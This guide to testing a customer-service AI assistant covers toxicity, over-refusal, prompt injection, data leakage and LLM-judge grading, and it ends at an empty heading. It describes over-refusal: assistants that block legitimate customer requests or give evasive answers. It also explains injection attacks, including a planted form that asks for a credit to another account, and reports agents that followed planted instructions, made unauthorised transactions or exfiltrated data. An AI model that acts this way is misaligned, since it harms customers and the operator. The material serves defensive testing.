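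AIDX also varied the prestige of candidates' schools and former employers. The company must decide whether differences based on prestige count as bias, since experience at a large firm may be relevant to some jobs. The test left out age, religion, nationality, marital status and disability. This test and the ones for hallucination and harmful content took 44 working days in total, of which AIDX worked 40. The published accounts of both companies' tests describe the methods but give no scores, so they can help in designing a test but aren't evidence that either product is fair.

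### Types of toxic content and how serious they are

IMDA divides undesirable content into three groups: socially harmful content, such as hate and encouragement of self-harm; legally prohibited content, such as instructions for crimes; and content that breaks the company's own policy, such as comments on competitors. Harm can also be implicit, as when sarcasm about a group's "hard work" implies that its members cheat, so the test cases need to cover more than slurs and threats.

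Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, present RabakBench, a Singaporean set of test cases that uses severity levels. Of its six categories, insults and physical violence have a single level, and the other four have two:

| Category | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | Discriminatory | Hate speech |
| Sexual | Unsuitable for minors | Unsuitable for all ages |
| Self-harm | Thoughts of self-harm | Self-harm or suicide |
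| Other misconduct | Socially unacceptable | Illegal |

Suppose one version of the supplier's assistant gives five discriminatory answers out of 500, and another gives three answers out of 500 that contain hate speech. The second version has a lower failure rate, 0.6% against 1%, but the supplier would probably rather release the first.

It also matters how easily a prompt produces the content. The supplier tries three kinds of prompt:

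| Prompt | Example | Toxic answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | "Why has my bill doubled?" | 1 of 200 |
| Suggestive | "Are pensioners too slow to read a meter?" | 4 of 200 |
| Openly hostile | "Write something nasty about my foreign neighbours" | 10 of 200 |

The single failure in the first row is the most urgent because customers ask ordinary questions all day. At the measured failure rate, about 50 in every 10,000 of those questions would get an unprovoked toxic answer. One failure is too few for a reliable estimate, so the team should test more ordinary questions before relying on the figure. In longer conversations, the team can count how many messages it takes to get a toxic answer.

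What counts as toxic varies from place to place. A joke about religious dietary rules may be harmless in one country and blasphemous in another, and IMDA notes that an application in Thailand may have to prohibit mockery of the monarchy. AI Verify Foundation reports that AIDX tested Fourtitude's customer service chatbot in Malaysia by turning a set of starting prompts into attacks aimed at local religious, racial and cultural sensitivities. A ready-made English test would miss many of these sensitivities, so people who know the customers should write or review the test cases.

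### Measuring over-refusal alongside toxicity

AIDX also tested a public health chatbot run by Synapxe, Singapore's health technology agency, and rated each answer on a five-point scale from full refusal (the safest) to full compliance with an inappropriate request. A team using this scale also needs to test legitimate requests, as it does for questions about scope, so that an assistant that refuses everything does not pass.

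The most revealing safe prompts are those that look dangerous. XSTest, a public benchmark, has 250 of these and 200 unsafe prompts. The electricity supplier might ask its assistant, "How do I kill the power in an emergency?" IMDA recommends writing such questions for the product, because an electricity assistant may be right to decline many of the public ones as off-topic.

Suppose that 9,900 of 10,000 messages are ordinary and 100 are provocative. Version A gives toxic answers to 2% of the provocative messages and wrongly refuses 3% of the ordinary ones. Version B has rates of 1% and 12%. Version B therefore gives one fewer toxic answer than A but wrongly refuses 891 more ordinary messages. That could be worthwhile if the toxic answer would have encouraged a suicide, but hardly if it would have been a rude joke.

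Two measures of over-refusal are easy to confuse: the share of refused requests that should have been answered, and the share of legitimate requests that were refused. According to AI Verify Foundation, Changi Airport used the first to test its chatbot. If an assistant refuses 100 requests, 30 of them legitimate, the first measure is 30%. If customers made 1,000 legitimate requests in all, the second is only 3%.

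A model can be overcautious without explicitly refusing. SEEK's project found that strict safeguards could make answers neutral and passive, which a grader that searches for "I can't help with that" would miss. The project also warned that a crash or time-out can look like a successful safety block. The supplier should record these as errors so that server failures don't improve the model's toxicity score.

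### How toxicity classifiers fail

A toxicity classifier is a model that labels or scores text as harmful. Companies use classifiers to grade test answers and to filter live messages. Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, was the standard choice for years. It is still running in December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as its last day. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access after February and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. IMDA's guidelines from January still list Perspective as an option, but a team starting now should choose something else.

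Perspective's record is still instructive because researchers studied it closely. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or examined it. An early version scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. The service too often flagged African American English and slurs used within the groups they target, and it missed hate expressed indirectly. It scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

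Two technical faults in Perspective could mislead any team that tracks its scores over time. It scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so a long, polite answer that ended in an insult could get a low toxicity score. Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change. When researchers rescored one well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. A product team could have mistaken such a drop for an improvement in its assistant. The team can guard against this by keeping its old answers and rescoring them whenever the classifier changes.

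The bias against dialects comes partly from the people who label the training data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites research in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. When the researchers told human labellers which dialect a tweet was probably in, the labellers marked fewer of these tweets as offensive.

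Newer classifiers still have trouble telling harmful sentences from harmless ones across languages. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in 11 languages, including two current models built for multilingual moderation. The test sentences included pairs that used the same word once as an attack and once harmlessly. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than native speakers. More capable systems did better in nine languages but performed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with the Latin alphabet.

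Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for the online safety company Tuteliq, argue that classifiers make mistakes because they judge a message's words instead of what the message is used to do. "Don't tell your mum about our chats" is alarming from an adult stranger but harmless from a sister planning a surprise present. Their results support this explanation, but they have not tested whether a classifier built to recognise behaviour would do better.

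Chua and colleagues also found large differences when they tested 13 moderation systems on Singlish (Singapore's English-based creole), Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Their test is harder for filters than everyday conversation because 293 of its 1,341 original examples came from deliberate attempts to make existing filters fail, so the results are more useful for comparing filters than for predicting how often one will fail in use.

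Because a filter decides whose messages get through, the supplier can give it a parity test of its own. It needs harmless and harmful messages in each language its customers use, checked by native speakers. The results might look like this:

| Error | English | Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless messages flagged | 6 of 200, or 3% | 0 of 200, or 0% |
| Harmful messages missed | 20 of 200, or 10% | 190 of 200, or 95% |

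A team that reported only the first row would conclude that the filter treated Tamil speakers best, even though it can barely process Tamil. Sabadin and colleagues found that this can happen with real systems. Making the filter more sensitive for Tamil would help only if its scores separate harmful messages from harmless ones. Otherwise it would block more ordinary customers, and the supplier would need a different classifier or a Tamil-speaking reviewer.

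## Prompt-injection resistance and data leakage

In a prompt injection, someone deliberately writes text that makes the supplier's assistant follow their instructions instead of the supplier's. Other failures, such as a wrong fee or a rude answer, usually happen without the customer doing anything to cause them. A prompt injection is direct if the attacker types the text into the chat, and indirect if they hide it in material the assistant reads, such as a document or an email.

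Two other kinds of message look similar to prompt injections. In an ordinary harmful request, the user openly asks for something the assistant should decline. In a jailbreak, the user asks for the same thing in a form designed to get past the model's safety training.

| Kind of message | Who writes it | For the supplier's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful request | The user | A customer asks how to make a meter record too little |
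| Jailbreak | The user | The customer asks the same question as if for a scene in a novel |
| Direct injection | The user | A customer poses as a manager and declares that the $50 limit no longer applies |
| Indirect injection | Someone else | A form from a letting agent, which a tenant uploads, tells the assistant to credit a different account |

IMDA treats jailbreaks and direct injection as the same thing, and one message can be both, but the distinction still matters for testing. Advice on tampering with meters is objectionable on any website, so the model's developer has probably trained it to decline. A $50 credit is routine and is wrong only if it breaks the supplier's own rules, so a toxicity filter would not flag a request for one.

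In an indirect injection, the tenant who uploads the form means no harm and may never learn what it contained. IMDA warns that filters on users' messages may miss these attacks because the harmful text is not in the message.

### Why models follow planted instructions

The application joins the system prompt, the customer's message and any retrieved documents into one text, which the model then continues. Labels mark where each part begins, and developers train models to give some parts priority. The GPT-6 Astra system card (OpenAI, 2026) also describes training the model to identify injection attempts. But models learn these priorities only from examples, and nothing in the software enforces them. A database, by contrast, can receive a command and a customer's name through separate channels, so the name never runs as a command.

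*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 study from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes agent hijacking as an old computer security problem. Systems are vulnerable when they do not clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

The model has to distinguish instructions in a document that are meant for the customer from instructions aimed at itself, and it will sometimes get this wrong. It cannot ignore them all, because the supplier's help page tells people who are moving to send a final meter reading, and the assistant should pass that on.

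### Testing with a harmless instruction

To test for indirect injection, IMDA advises a team to start by listing the outside sources that the application reads. For the supplier, these include uploaded forms and emails from customers. The team then plants a harmless instruction in a test document, such as to end the answer with a particular unusual word, and asks an ordinary question that leads the assistant to read the document. If the word appears, the assistant has treated data as an instruction. In a more realistic version, the planted text asks for a forbidden credit to a test account, and the team checks the balance afterwards.

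The team should run the same question with a clean copy of the document to check that the planted text caused the result. It should also confirm that the assistant read the document. OpenAI recorded a similar check in a browsing test where agents could reach a simulated message board containing improper instructions. GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol both found the board in at least 97.5% of runs. Sol engaged with it in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed them. Astra's score of zero would not have shown resistance if it had not found the board.

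IMDA also recommends measuring how well the application does its normal job, with and without an attack, because an assistant could resist every planted instruction by refusing to read uploaded forms.

### Following an instruction and causing harm

Suppose the supplier's team plants a request for an undeserved $50 credit in 100 test forms and gets these results:

| Stage | Number of runs | Share of the 96 forms read |
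|---|---|---|
| The assistant read the form | 96 | 100% |
| It tried to pay the credit | 12 | 12.5% |
| The money reached the account | 3 | 3.1% |

In the other nine runs, the payment tool rejected the credit because it found no record of a power cut at the address. The 12.5% rate measures how easily an attacker can steer the model, and the 3.1% rate how often the whole application causes a loss. A team that recorded only the 3.1% would not know how much that figure depended on the payment tool's check. If an engineer later removed the check, wrongful credits would rise from three to 12.

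The same distinction applies to private data. IMDA separates the disclosure rate, the share of cases in which the assistant reveals sensitive data, from the compliance rate, which also counts failed attempts to reveal it. If the assistant agrees to reveal a customer's address but gives the wrong one, it has complied without disclosing the address, and it may give the right one next time.

Successful attacks also differ in how much harm they do. CAISI tested five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. File theft had a low success rate, but CAISI argues that its consequences still make it a serious risk.

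### Opponents who adapt

If the assistant gives false answers to 2% of a representative set of billing questions, the supplier can expect a rate of about 2% in use, because customers don't search for questions it gets wrong. The same reasoning doesn't hold for attacks, because attackers search for ones that work. Suppose the team tries 500 known attacks, and 499 always fail while one always works. Only 0.2% of the attacks work, but an attacker who finds the right one will succeed every time. An attacker may also invent an attack that the team hasn't tried.

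Many company tests use attacks fixed in advance. AIDX's test of Fourtitude's chatbots, for example, combined 680 hostile prompts with ten known attack techniques, according to IMDA. A good result on such a set means the application resists those prompts.

CAISI measured how much difference adaptation makes. It used AgentDojo, a free test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, workplace messaging and banking. In each scenario, an agent working on a legitimate task comes across data containing a harmful instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent carries it out.

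The agent ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, which was then among the models most resistant to these attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and tested them on other office tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the supplier's assistant.

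The model is now more than two years old, so the 81% doesn't show how a current one would do. But newer models are still vulnerable. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models and found at least one successful attack against every model. Attackers who adapt can beat defences that pass fixed tests.

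Each model faced an average of about 19,000 attempts, so one success is a low bar. The models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, and more capable models were not always more resistant, so the supplier should check injection results when it chooses a model. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on less resistant ones too, but the reverse was not true. A team that tests only with attacks developed against a less resistant model may therefore overestimate how safe a more resistant one is.

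### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 2%, the chance is 18% after ten attempts, 64% after 50 and 98% after 200.

In practice, attack attempts are often not independent. When CAISI tried its five malicious tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded on every task. Some tasks must therefore have been easy for the attacker, while others kept failing.

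The same failure rate can reflect different risks. Suppose the supplier tries 100 attacks once each and two succeed. If each attack works 2% of the time, an attacker who repeats any one of them 50 times has a 64% chance of success. If two always work and the other 98 never do, repeating one attack gains nothing, but an attacker who tries 50 different ones has a 75% chance of finding at least one that works. The team can tell these situations apart by running each attack several times and recording each attack's results separately.

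Some system cards now report repeated attempts. OpenAI tested its models on 1,810 indirect attacks from contests run by the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat gives figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model:

| Model and setting | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan attacks | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan attacks | 15 | 8.5% |
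| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |

The tests differed, so the two companies' figures are not comparable. Within each company's results, the differences are large. Astra was breached less than a third as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, and Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one setting but failed often in another. Repeated attempts against Opus 4.6 were also far from independent. The chance of a breach was 17.8% on a single attempt and reached 79% by the 200th, whereas independent attempts would have reached 79% by the eighth.

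Astra's 8.5% probably understates the risk from a determined attacker. The attacks came from contests held by April 2026, months before OpenAI released Astra, so nobody had designed them to beat it.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against direct attacks, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. If the supplier tested only what customers type, it would miss these more dangerous attacks.

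### Testing or limiting what the assistant can do

No test can rule out a successful attack, so the supplier can also limit the damage one could do. The payment tool can itself check that a credit goes to the logged-in customer's account, that the address had a power cut, and that the customer's credits for the year stay within $50. It can also stop after 60 credits in a day, twice the usual number, so that the supplier pays out at most $3,000 a day even if every attack succeeds.

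Limits can also block legitimate credits. A storm that cuts off thousands of homes would use up the 60 credits by mid-morning, when customers need them most. Limits can have gaps too, such as the missing cap on the total that allowed three $40 credits, and the supplier would find these only by testing. Restricting payments also won't stop the assistant from promising a refund that the company does not owe.

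Software limits, such as the payment tool's checks, work whatever the model has read. An instruction to the model works only when the model follows it, and an attacker may inject another instruction to ignore it. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when to ask for the user's approval. In simulated workplaces, the policy reduced unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs, and from 6.8% to 4.3% of Astra's. It did not reduce Astra's rate of data exfiltration (sending data where it should not go), which was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

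IMDA calls testing with hostile prompts necessary but insufficient for security. The supplier should probably start by limiting the harms it could not undo, especially leaks of customer data. Spending an afternoon removing access the assistant does not need is likely to protect customers better than running another 500 test attacks. Testing is then most useful for finding gaps in those limits and measuring failures they do not cover.

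### Data leakage with and without an attacker

Data leakage is the disclosure of information to someone who is not entitled to it, so whether an answer is a leak depends on who receives it. In IMDA's example, a bank employee may look up clients' balances through an internal chatbot, but revealing them through a public chatbot would be an immediate violation. Each of the supplier's test cases therefore has to specify which customer is logged in as well as what that customer asks.

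Prompt injection is a common cause of leaks, but ordinary questions can cause them too. According to IMDA, the document search may open files the user has no right to see, or retrieve private details the question doesn't require. IMDA also notes that a model may repeat sensitive information memorised during training or fine-tuning, which is a reason to remove customers' names from old conversations before using them as examples. OpenAI's workplace tests used ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions to provoke mistakes. Each task could be completed safely, but Astra still sent data to the wrong place in more than 4% of runs.

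The supplier can test for leaks with canary phrases, which are invented markers that should never appear in an answer. Suppose the team creates 20 fictional customers, gives each a unique phone number and logs in as somebody else. It asks 100 ordinary questions, such as whether other people on the street have had trouble with their new meters. A text search then finds one of the invented numbers in three of the answers.

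Nobody attacked the assistant, so training it to resist injection would not fix the problem. The document search needs to check which records the customer may see. Once it does, the team can repeat the questions and add tests with planted instructions. If the search can no longer reach other customers' records, an attacker cannot extract them through it either.

The text search can miss serious leaks, such as the answer "Your neighbour at number 12 is behind with her bill", which contains no phone number. IMDA advises using canary phrases sparingly, because they can affect how the application behaves. As with toxicity, the tests should also include legitimate requests, such as a customer asking for her own balance.

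Internal applications for staff need these tests too. AI Verify Foundation reports that some companies in the Singapore pilot red-teamed internal applications because a malicious employee could do serious harm. In one of these tests, the security company Vulcan tried to extract confidential product information from a manufacturer's internal chatbot. According to IMDA, safeguards that worked in English could fail in Chinese, and document retrieval increased how much information could leak. The recommendations were to remove sensitive details from documents before adding them to the store, check access to each document, and test in every language the chatbot supports.

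The system prompt can leak as well. A leak is little more than embarrassing if the supplier's prompt contains only guidance on tone, but if it contains the password for the payment tool, anyone who obtains the password may be able to issue credits without going through the assistant. The supplier should store passwords and other secrets outside the prompt and, as IMDA recommends, avoid relying on the system prompt as a critical security control.

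## Graders: who or what decides that an answer has failed

A text search misses some leaks, and nobody has time to read every answer, so the supplier needs more than one kind of grader. It also has to know how often each is wrong, because a grader's mistakes distort the measured failure rate.

### Four kinds of grader

| Grader | What it can decide | Cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Whether a test account's balance changed | Almost nothing per answer | Fails correct answers in an unexpected form, misses paraphrases |
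| Small classifier | Whether a text belongs to one category, such as insults | Low per answer, but someone has to train it or find a suitable one | Reacts to words more than meaning |
| LLM judge | Whether an answer contradicts the tariff documents | Moderate, plus experts' time to check it | Changes its verdict with small changes in wording, favours long answers |
| Human expert | Tone, hard cases and anything else the expert understands | High, and slow | Tires, disagrees with colleagues, changes standards |

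Anthropic recommends grading with rules where possible, with language models where rules are too rigid, and with people mainly for checking. The developers' guide *evals faq* similarly argues that a simple text check takes so little work that it is probably worth having. For an LLM judge, it says a team should consider whether the failure is important enough to justify the work of aligning the judge with the team's experts.

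When a task is split into steps, a rule can sometimes grade a step that would otherwise need a judge. AI Verify Foundation describes how the testing firm Softserve tested a Singapore hospital's tool that summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up. Softserve compared the facts the tool extracted with an expert's version, then used ordinary code to work out what the medical guideline recommends for those facts. The supplier could check exit fees in the same way, by extracting the date a customer gave notice and calculating the fee with code.

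Most tests in the Singapore pilot combined several kinds of grader. AI Verify Foundation's table lists human reviewers in 14 of the 17 applications, LLM judges in 13, rules in nine, measures of text similarity in five and smaller models in four. The accompanying text gives 14 for LLM judges, 13 for human reviewers and 10 for rules. Either way, most testers used both LLM judges and human reviewers.

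### Instructions for an LLM judge

The judge's prompt contains the customer's question, the assistant's answer, the definition of the failure and the relevant tariff passage. Anthropic advises using a separate judge for each dimension and letting it answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. The supplier should pass those cases to a person, because dropping them would leave the answers that are hardest to judge out of the failure rate.

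A verdict of pass or fail is usually detailed enough. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10. When compared with human scores, its ratings formed only three distinct groups (1–2, 3–5 and 6–10), so a change from 7 to 8 on such a scale may mean nothing.

A judge can also compare two answers and pick the better one. According to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), comparing answers can reveal differences that separate scores miss, and the results are likely to change less than separate scores when the judge model changes. But the better answer may still contain the wrong fee, so a release test needs a verdict on each answer.

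### Checking a judge against experts

To validate a judge, two experts label a sample of answers without seeing its verdicts, and settle their disagreements. The team then calculates two rates:

- Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge flags.
- Specificity is the share of good answers that the judge passes.

Suppose the supplier's judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, so it wrongly flags 5% of good answers. If 2% of 10,000 answers truly fail, the results are:

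| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Good answers | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 6.5% of answers, more than three times the true failure rate, and three quarters of its flags (490 of 650) are false. It is still useful for finding failures, because a person who read the 650 flagged answers would find 160, compared with about 13 in 650 answers chosen at random.

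Overall accuracy is a poor way to assess this judge. It agrees with the experts on 9,470 answers, or 94.7%, but a useless judge that passed everything would agree on 98%. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

*κ* = (*A* − *C*)/(1 − *C*)

Here *A* is the observed agreement and *C* is the agreement expected if the judge and the experts gave their verdicts independently, at their actual overall rates. *C* is 0.02 × 0.065 + 0.98 × 0.935, or 0.918, so kappa is about 0.36, compared with 0 for the useless judge.

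Kappa has a weakness too, because its value depends on how common failures are. If half the sample were failures, the same judge would have a kappa of 0.75. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend averaging sensitivity and specificity, which gives 87.5% for the supplier's judge in either sample.

Two judges graded the same 1,000 answers, of which 83 were failures. Judge A caught 63 failures and wrongly flagged 133 good answers. Judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. B had higher accuracy (90% against 85%), but A had higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%). A is the better choice if people will read the flagged answers. A's higher balanced accuracy matters less for comparing two versions of a product, because its extra false alarms add noise. At these rates, both judges would need about the same number of answers to detect a small difference between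 the versions.

Rare failures also make sensitivity hard to measure. A random sample of 200 answers from the supplier would contain only about four failures. The team can add failures from complaints or write some itself, although deliberate errors may be easier to spot. If it collects failures only from answers the judge has flagged, the judge will appear to catch every one.

### Correcting the failure rate

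If the team knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can estimate the true failure rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the supplier, this is (0.065 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015/0.75, or 2%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which dates from a 1978 paper on medical screening.

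When failures are rare, a small error in specificity can change the result a lot. If the specificity measured on the experts' sample had been 97%, the estimate would be 4.5%. At 93% it would be −0.7%, which is impossible. The estimate is even less reliable when the judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

Lee and colleagues therefore calculate a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the test and the experts' sample. Leaving out their adjustment for small samples, the 95% margin is:

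1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *r*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *r*)²*t*(1 − *t*)/*m*₀]/(*s* + *t* − 1)

In this formula, *p* is the flagged rate among *n* answers, *r* is the corrected rate, *s* is sensitivity and *t* is specificity. The experts have labelled *m*₁ failures and *m*₀ good answers. With 50 failures and 200 good answers, the supplier's margin is about 4 percentage points, so the true rate could be from 0% to 6%. Judging more answers would barely reduce that margin, because almost all the uncertainty comes from measuring specificity on only 200 good answers.

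The supplier would do better to have its experts label 250 random answers, without using the judge. If the true failure rate were 2%, the margin of error would be about 1.7 percentage points. Lee and colleagues show that an LLM judge helps most when about half the answers fail. On a benchmark of people's preferences between chatbots, none of the seven judges they examined improved on human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark. If the supplier's judge flags 80% of failed answers, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than about 1% of good answers to be worth using for this estimate.

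*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests only whether the failure rate is below a chosen limit. The method converts the limit into a flagged rate, then lowers that rate to allow for uncertainty about the judge, so that an unsafe application has at most a 5% chance of passing. For a true limit of 2%, the supplier's flagged rate would have to be below about 4%. Even a flawless assistant would normally miss that target, because the judge wrongly flags 5% of good answers. The method is better suited to higher limits, such as the 25% in the paper's main example.

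Prediction-powered inference combines both sources of evidence. It starts with the experts' failure rate in a random sample and uses the judge only to adjust it:

estimate = experts' rate in the sample + *λ* × (judge's rate in all answers − judge's rate in the sample)

Suppose the experts find six failures in 250 answers (2.4%). The judge flags 7.2% of the same answers but 6.5% of all 10,000, which suggests that the sample has slightly more failures than usual. The weight *λ* depends on the quality of the judge and is roughly 0.25 here, so the estimate falls to 2.2%. With a poor judge, *λ* is close to zero and the estimate stays close to the experts' rate. The supplier would gain little, since its margin of error would shrink from about 1.7 points to 1.6. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found a much larger gain relative to the simple correction when comparing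 chatbots by how often people preferred them. Prediction-powered inference gave intervals 35 to 44 points wide, against 76 to 96 for the simple correction.

A team comparing two model versions has to check the judge on both. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same sensitivity and specificity increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind, because the judge was much less reliable on Gemma's answers. Prediction-powered inference, using labelled answers from each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points. When a judge is this weak, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for a more favourable formula.

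### When the experts change their standard

All these methods treat the experts' labels as correct, but experts may change their minds as they read. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners build graders for a model that picked out well-known names in tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the answers, but grading also helped them form and refine those criteria, and several realised they needed to change earlier grades. The researchers call this criteria drift.

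For example, a reviewer at the supplier might pass the answer "The exit fee is usually $75". Thirty answers later, she decides that "usually" will lead customers to expect exceptions, and starts counting such answers as failures. If the judge had caught 16 of the 20 failures in her sample, its sensitivity was 80%. Under her new standard, six more answers in the sample fail, and the judge flagged none of them. Its sensitivity drops to 16/26, or 62%, although the judge has not changed.

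Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before reading answers. That is a broad claim to base on nine people, each of whom used the tool for at most 40 minutes. Reviewers still need a written definition to start from. The supplier's experts can grade a first batch, revise the definition and regrade the batch. They should then keep the definition fixed while they label a new sample to validate the judge. If the definition changes later, they have to regrade that sample too.

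If a language model did all the reading, the team would miss some of the problems that prompt these revisions. *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025) gives the example of users who keep complaining about "lag". A model might file the complaints under "performance issues", and the team would never notice that slow replies were a recurring problem.

### The case against LLM judges

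GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time in a 2023 study, about as often as people agreed with each other, according to *Conversation-as-Data RAG*. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that such results do not justify the widespread use of LLM judges. They challenge four assumptions:

- LLM judges can stand in for people. Agreement with human labels proves little if those labels are poor. In one well-known benchmark, people rated the fluency of summaries from 1 to 5. Later studies compared LLM judges with those ratings but gave the judges different definitions and scales, such as 1 to 100.
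- LLM judges are capable evaluators. They may apply their own idea of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and favour an answer for its length or position. In one study, small changes to harmful answers led safety judges to classify up to 100% of them as harmless.
- LLM judges can safely be used at scale. They tend to favour answers from related models, so using them for both training and testing can inflate scores.
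- LLM judges are cheap. Chehbouni and colleagues accept that they usually cost less than people, but object that this ignores lost work for human labellers, energy use and possible discrimination.

The correction methods partly answer the second objection. A judge that makes mistakes can still be useful if the team has measured its error rates and those rates stay the same. If a new version of the assistant apologises more often and the judge is more likely to pass answers that apologise, the sensitivity measured on the old version no longer applies. The supplier can test for this by adding "I'm sorry for the inconvenience" to 50 known failures and seeing whether the verdicts change.

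These methods do not address the first objection. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements, and treat the result as the truth. *EuroExec* (2026), which favours human evaluation of open-ended tasks, acknowledges that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers. The problem is smaller for tariff statements, where a document usually settles the matter, than for toxicity, where reasonable people disagree.

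Evidence other than labels can help test an LLM judge. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* describes pairing LLM judges with experiments on users. The supplier should not expose customers to unsafe answers as an experiment, but it can check whether conversations the judge flags lead to more complaints.

AI Verify Foundation quotes the consultancy PwC, which recognised the risk that a judge model might favour related models but had not seen this in its own tests. PwC gives no figures, so using a judge from a different developer is still a sensible precaution.

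The two sides disagree less than the title *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* suggests. Chehbouni and colleagues accept that properly implemented LLM judges could be valuable, partly because they would spare people from reading traumatic material. AI Verify Foundation considers them unavoidable for many tasks, but says they need careful prompts, extensive expert checks and continued monitoring.

### When the grader is wrong and the answer is right

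Fixed rules can cause large errors too. CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% at first and 95% after fixes to the grading and tasks and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools.

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the benchmark's developers, separates these causes. The new scaffold alone raised the score from 42% to 78%. The other 17 points came from regrading eight tasks by hand and removing one that relied on a dataset no longer online.

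The developers had run each task three times and accepted answers within the range they expected from those runs. When all three runs gave the same number, the range did not allow for rounding. In Anthropic's example, a rule rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". Other tasks were ambiguous, and the grading rejected valid interpretations. The developers had not noticed these faults when they built the benchmark, because the best agents then solved only about 20% of the tasks.

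The 95% is not directly comparable with other models' scores because the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard shows a manually checked result only for Opus 4.5. Other models may also have lost points for correct answers.

The supplier's rules could make the same kind of mistake, for example by accepting "$75" but not "75 dollars". Reading the failed answers would reveal this, but the team should also read a sample of passed answers. If it checks only the failures for grading errors, its corrections can only make the assistant look safer. Graders can also pass answers that should have failed. The CORE-Bench developers note that another benchmark, TauBench, counted empty responses as successes.

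## Ready-made tools and benchmarks

The supplier does not have to write its own software for sending questions and counting failures, because free programs already do both. But people use the name "evaluation tool" for benchmarks and graders as well as for three other kinds of product:

- A test runner sends test cases to an application, passes the answers to a grader and saves the results.
- An attack generator writes hostile messages and may adapt them to the application's replies.
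- A recorder saves live conversations, along with the retrieved documents and tool calls, so that the team can study failures after launch.

Some products combine several of these tools, but a company that installs a test runner still needs test questions about topics such as exit fees. Companies can easily put off installing a recorder, but AI Verify Foundation reports that a lack of detailed records from inside the application hampered testing in four of the 17 cases in the Singapore pilot.

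### How six common tools work

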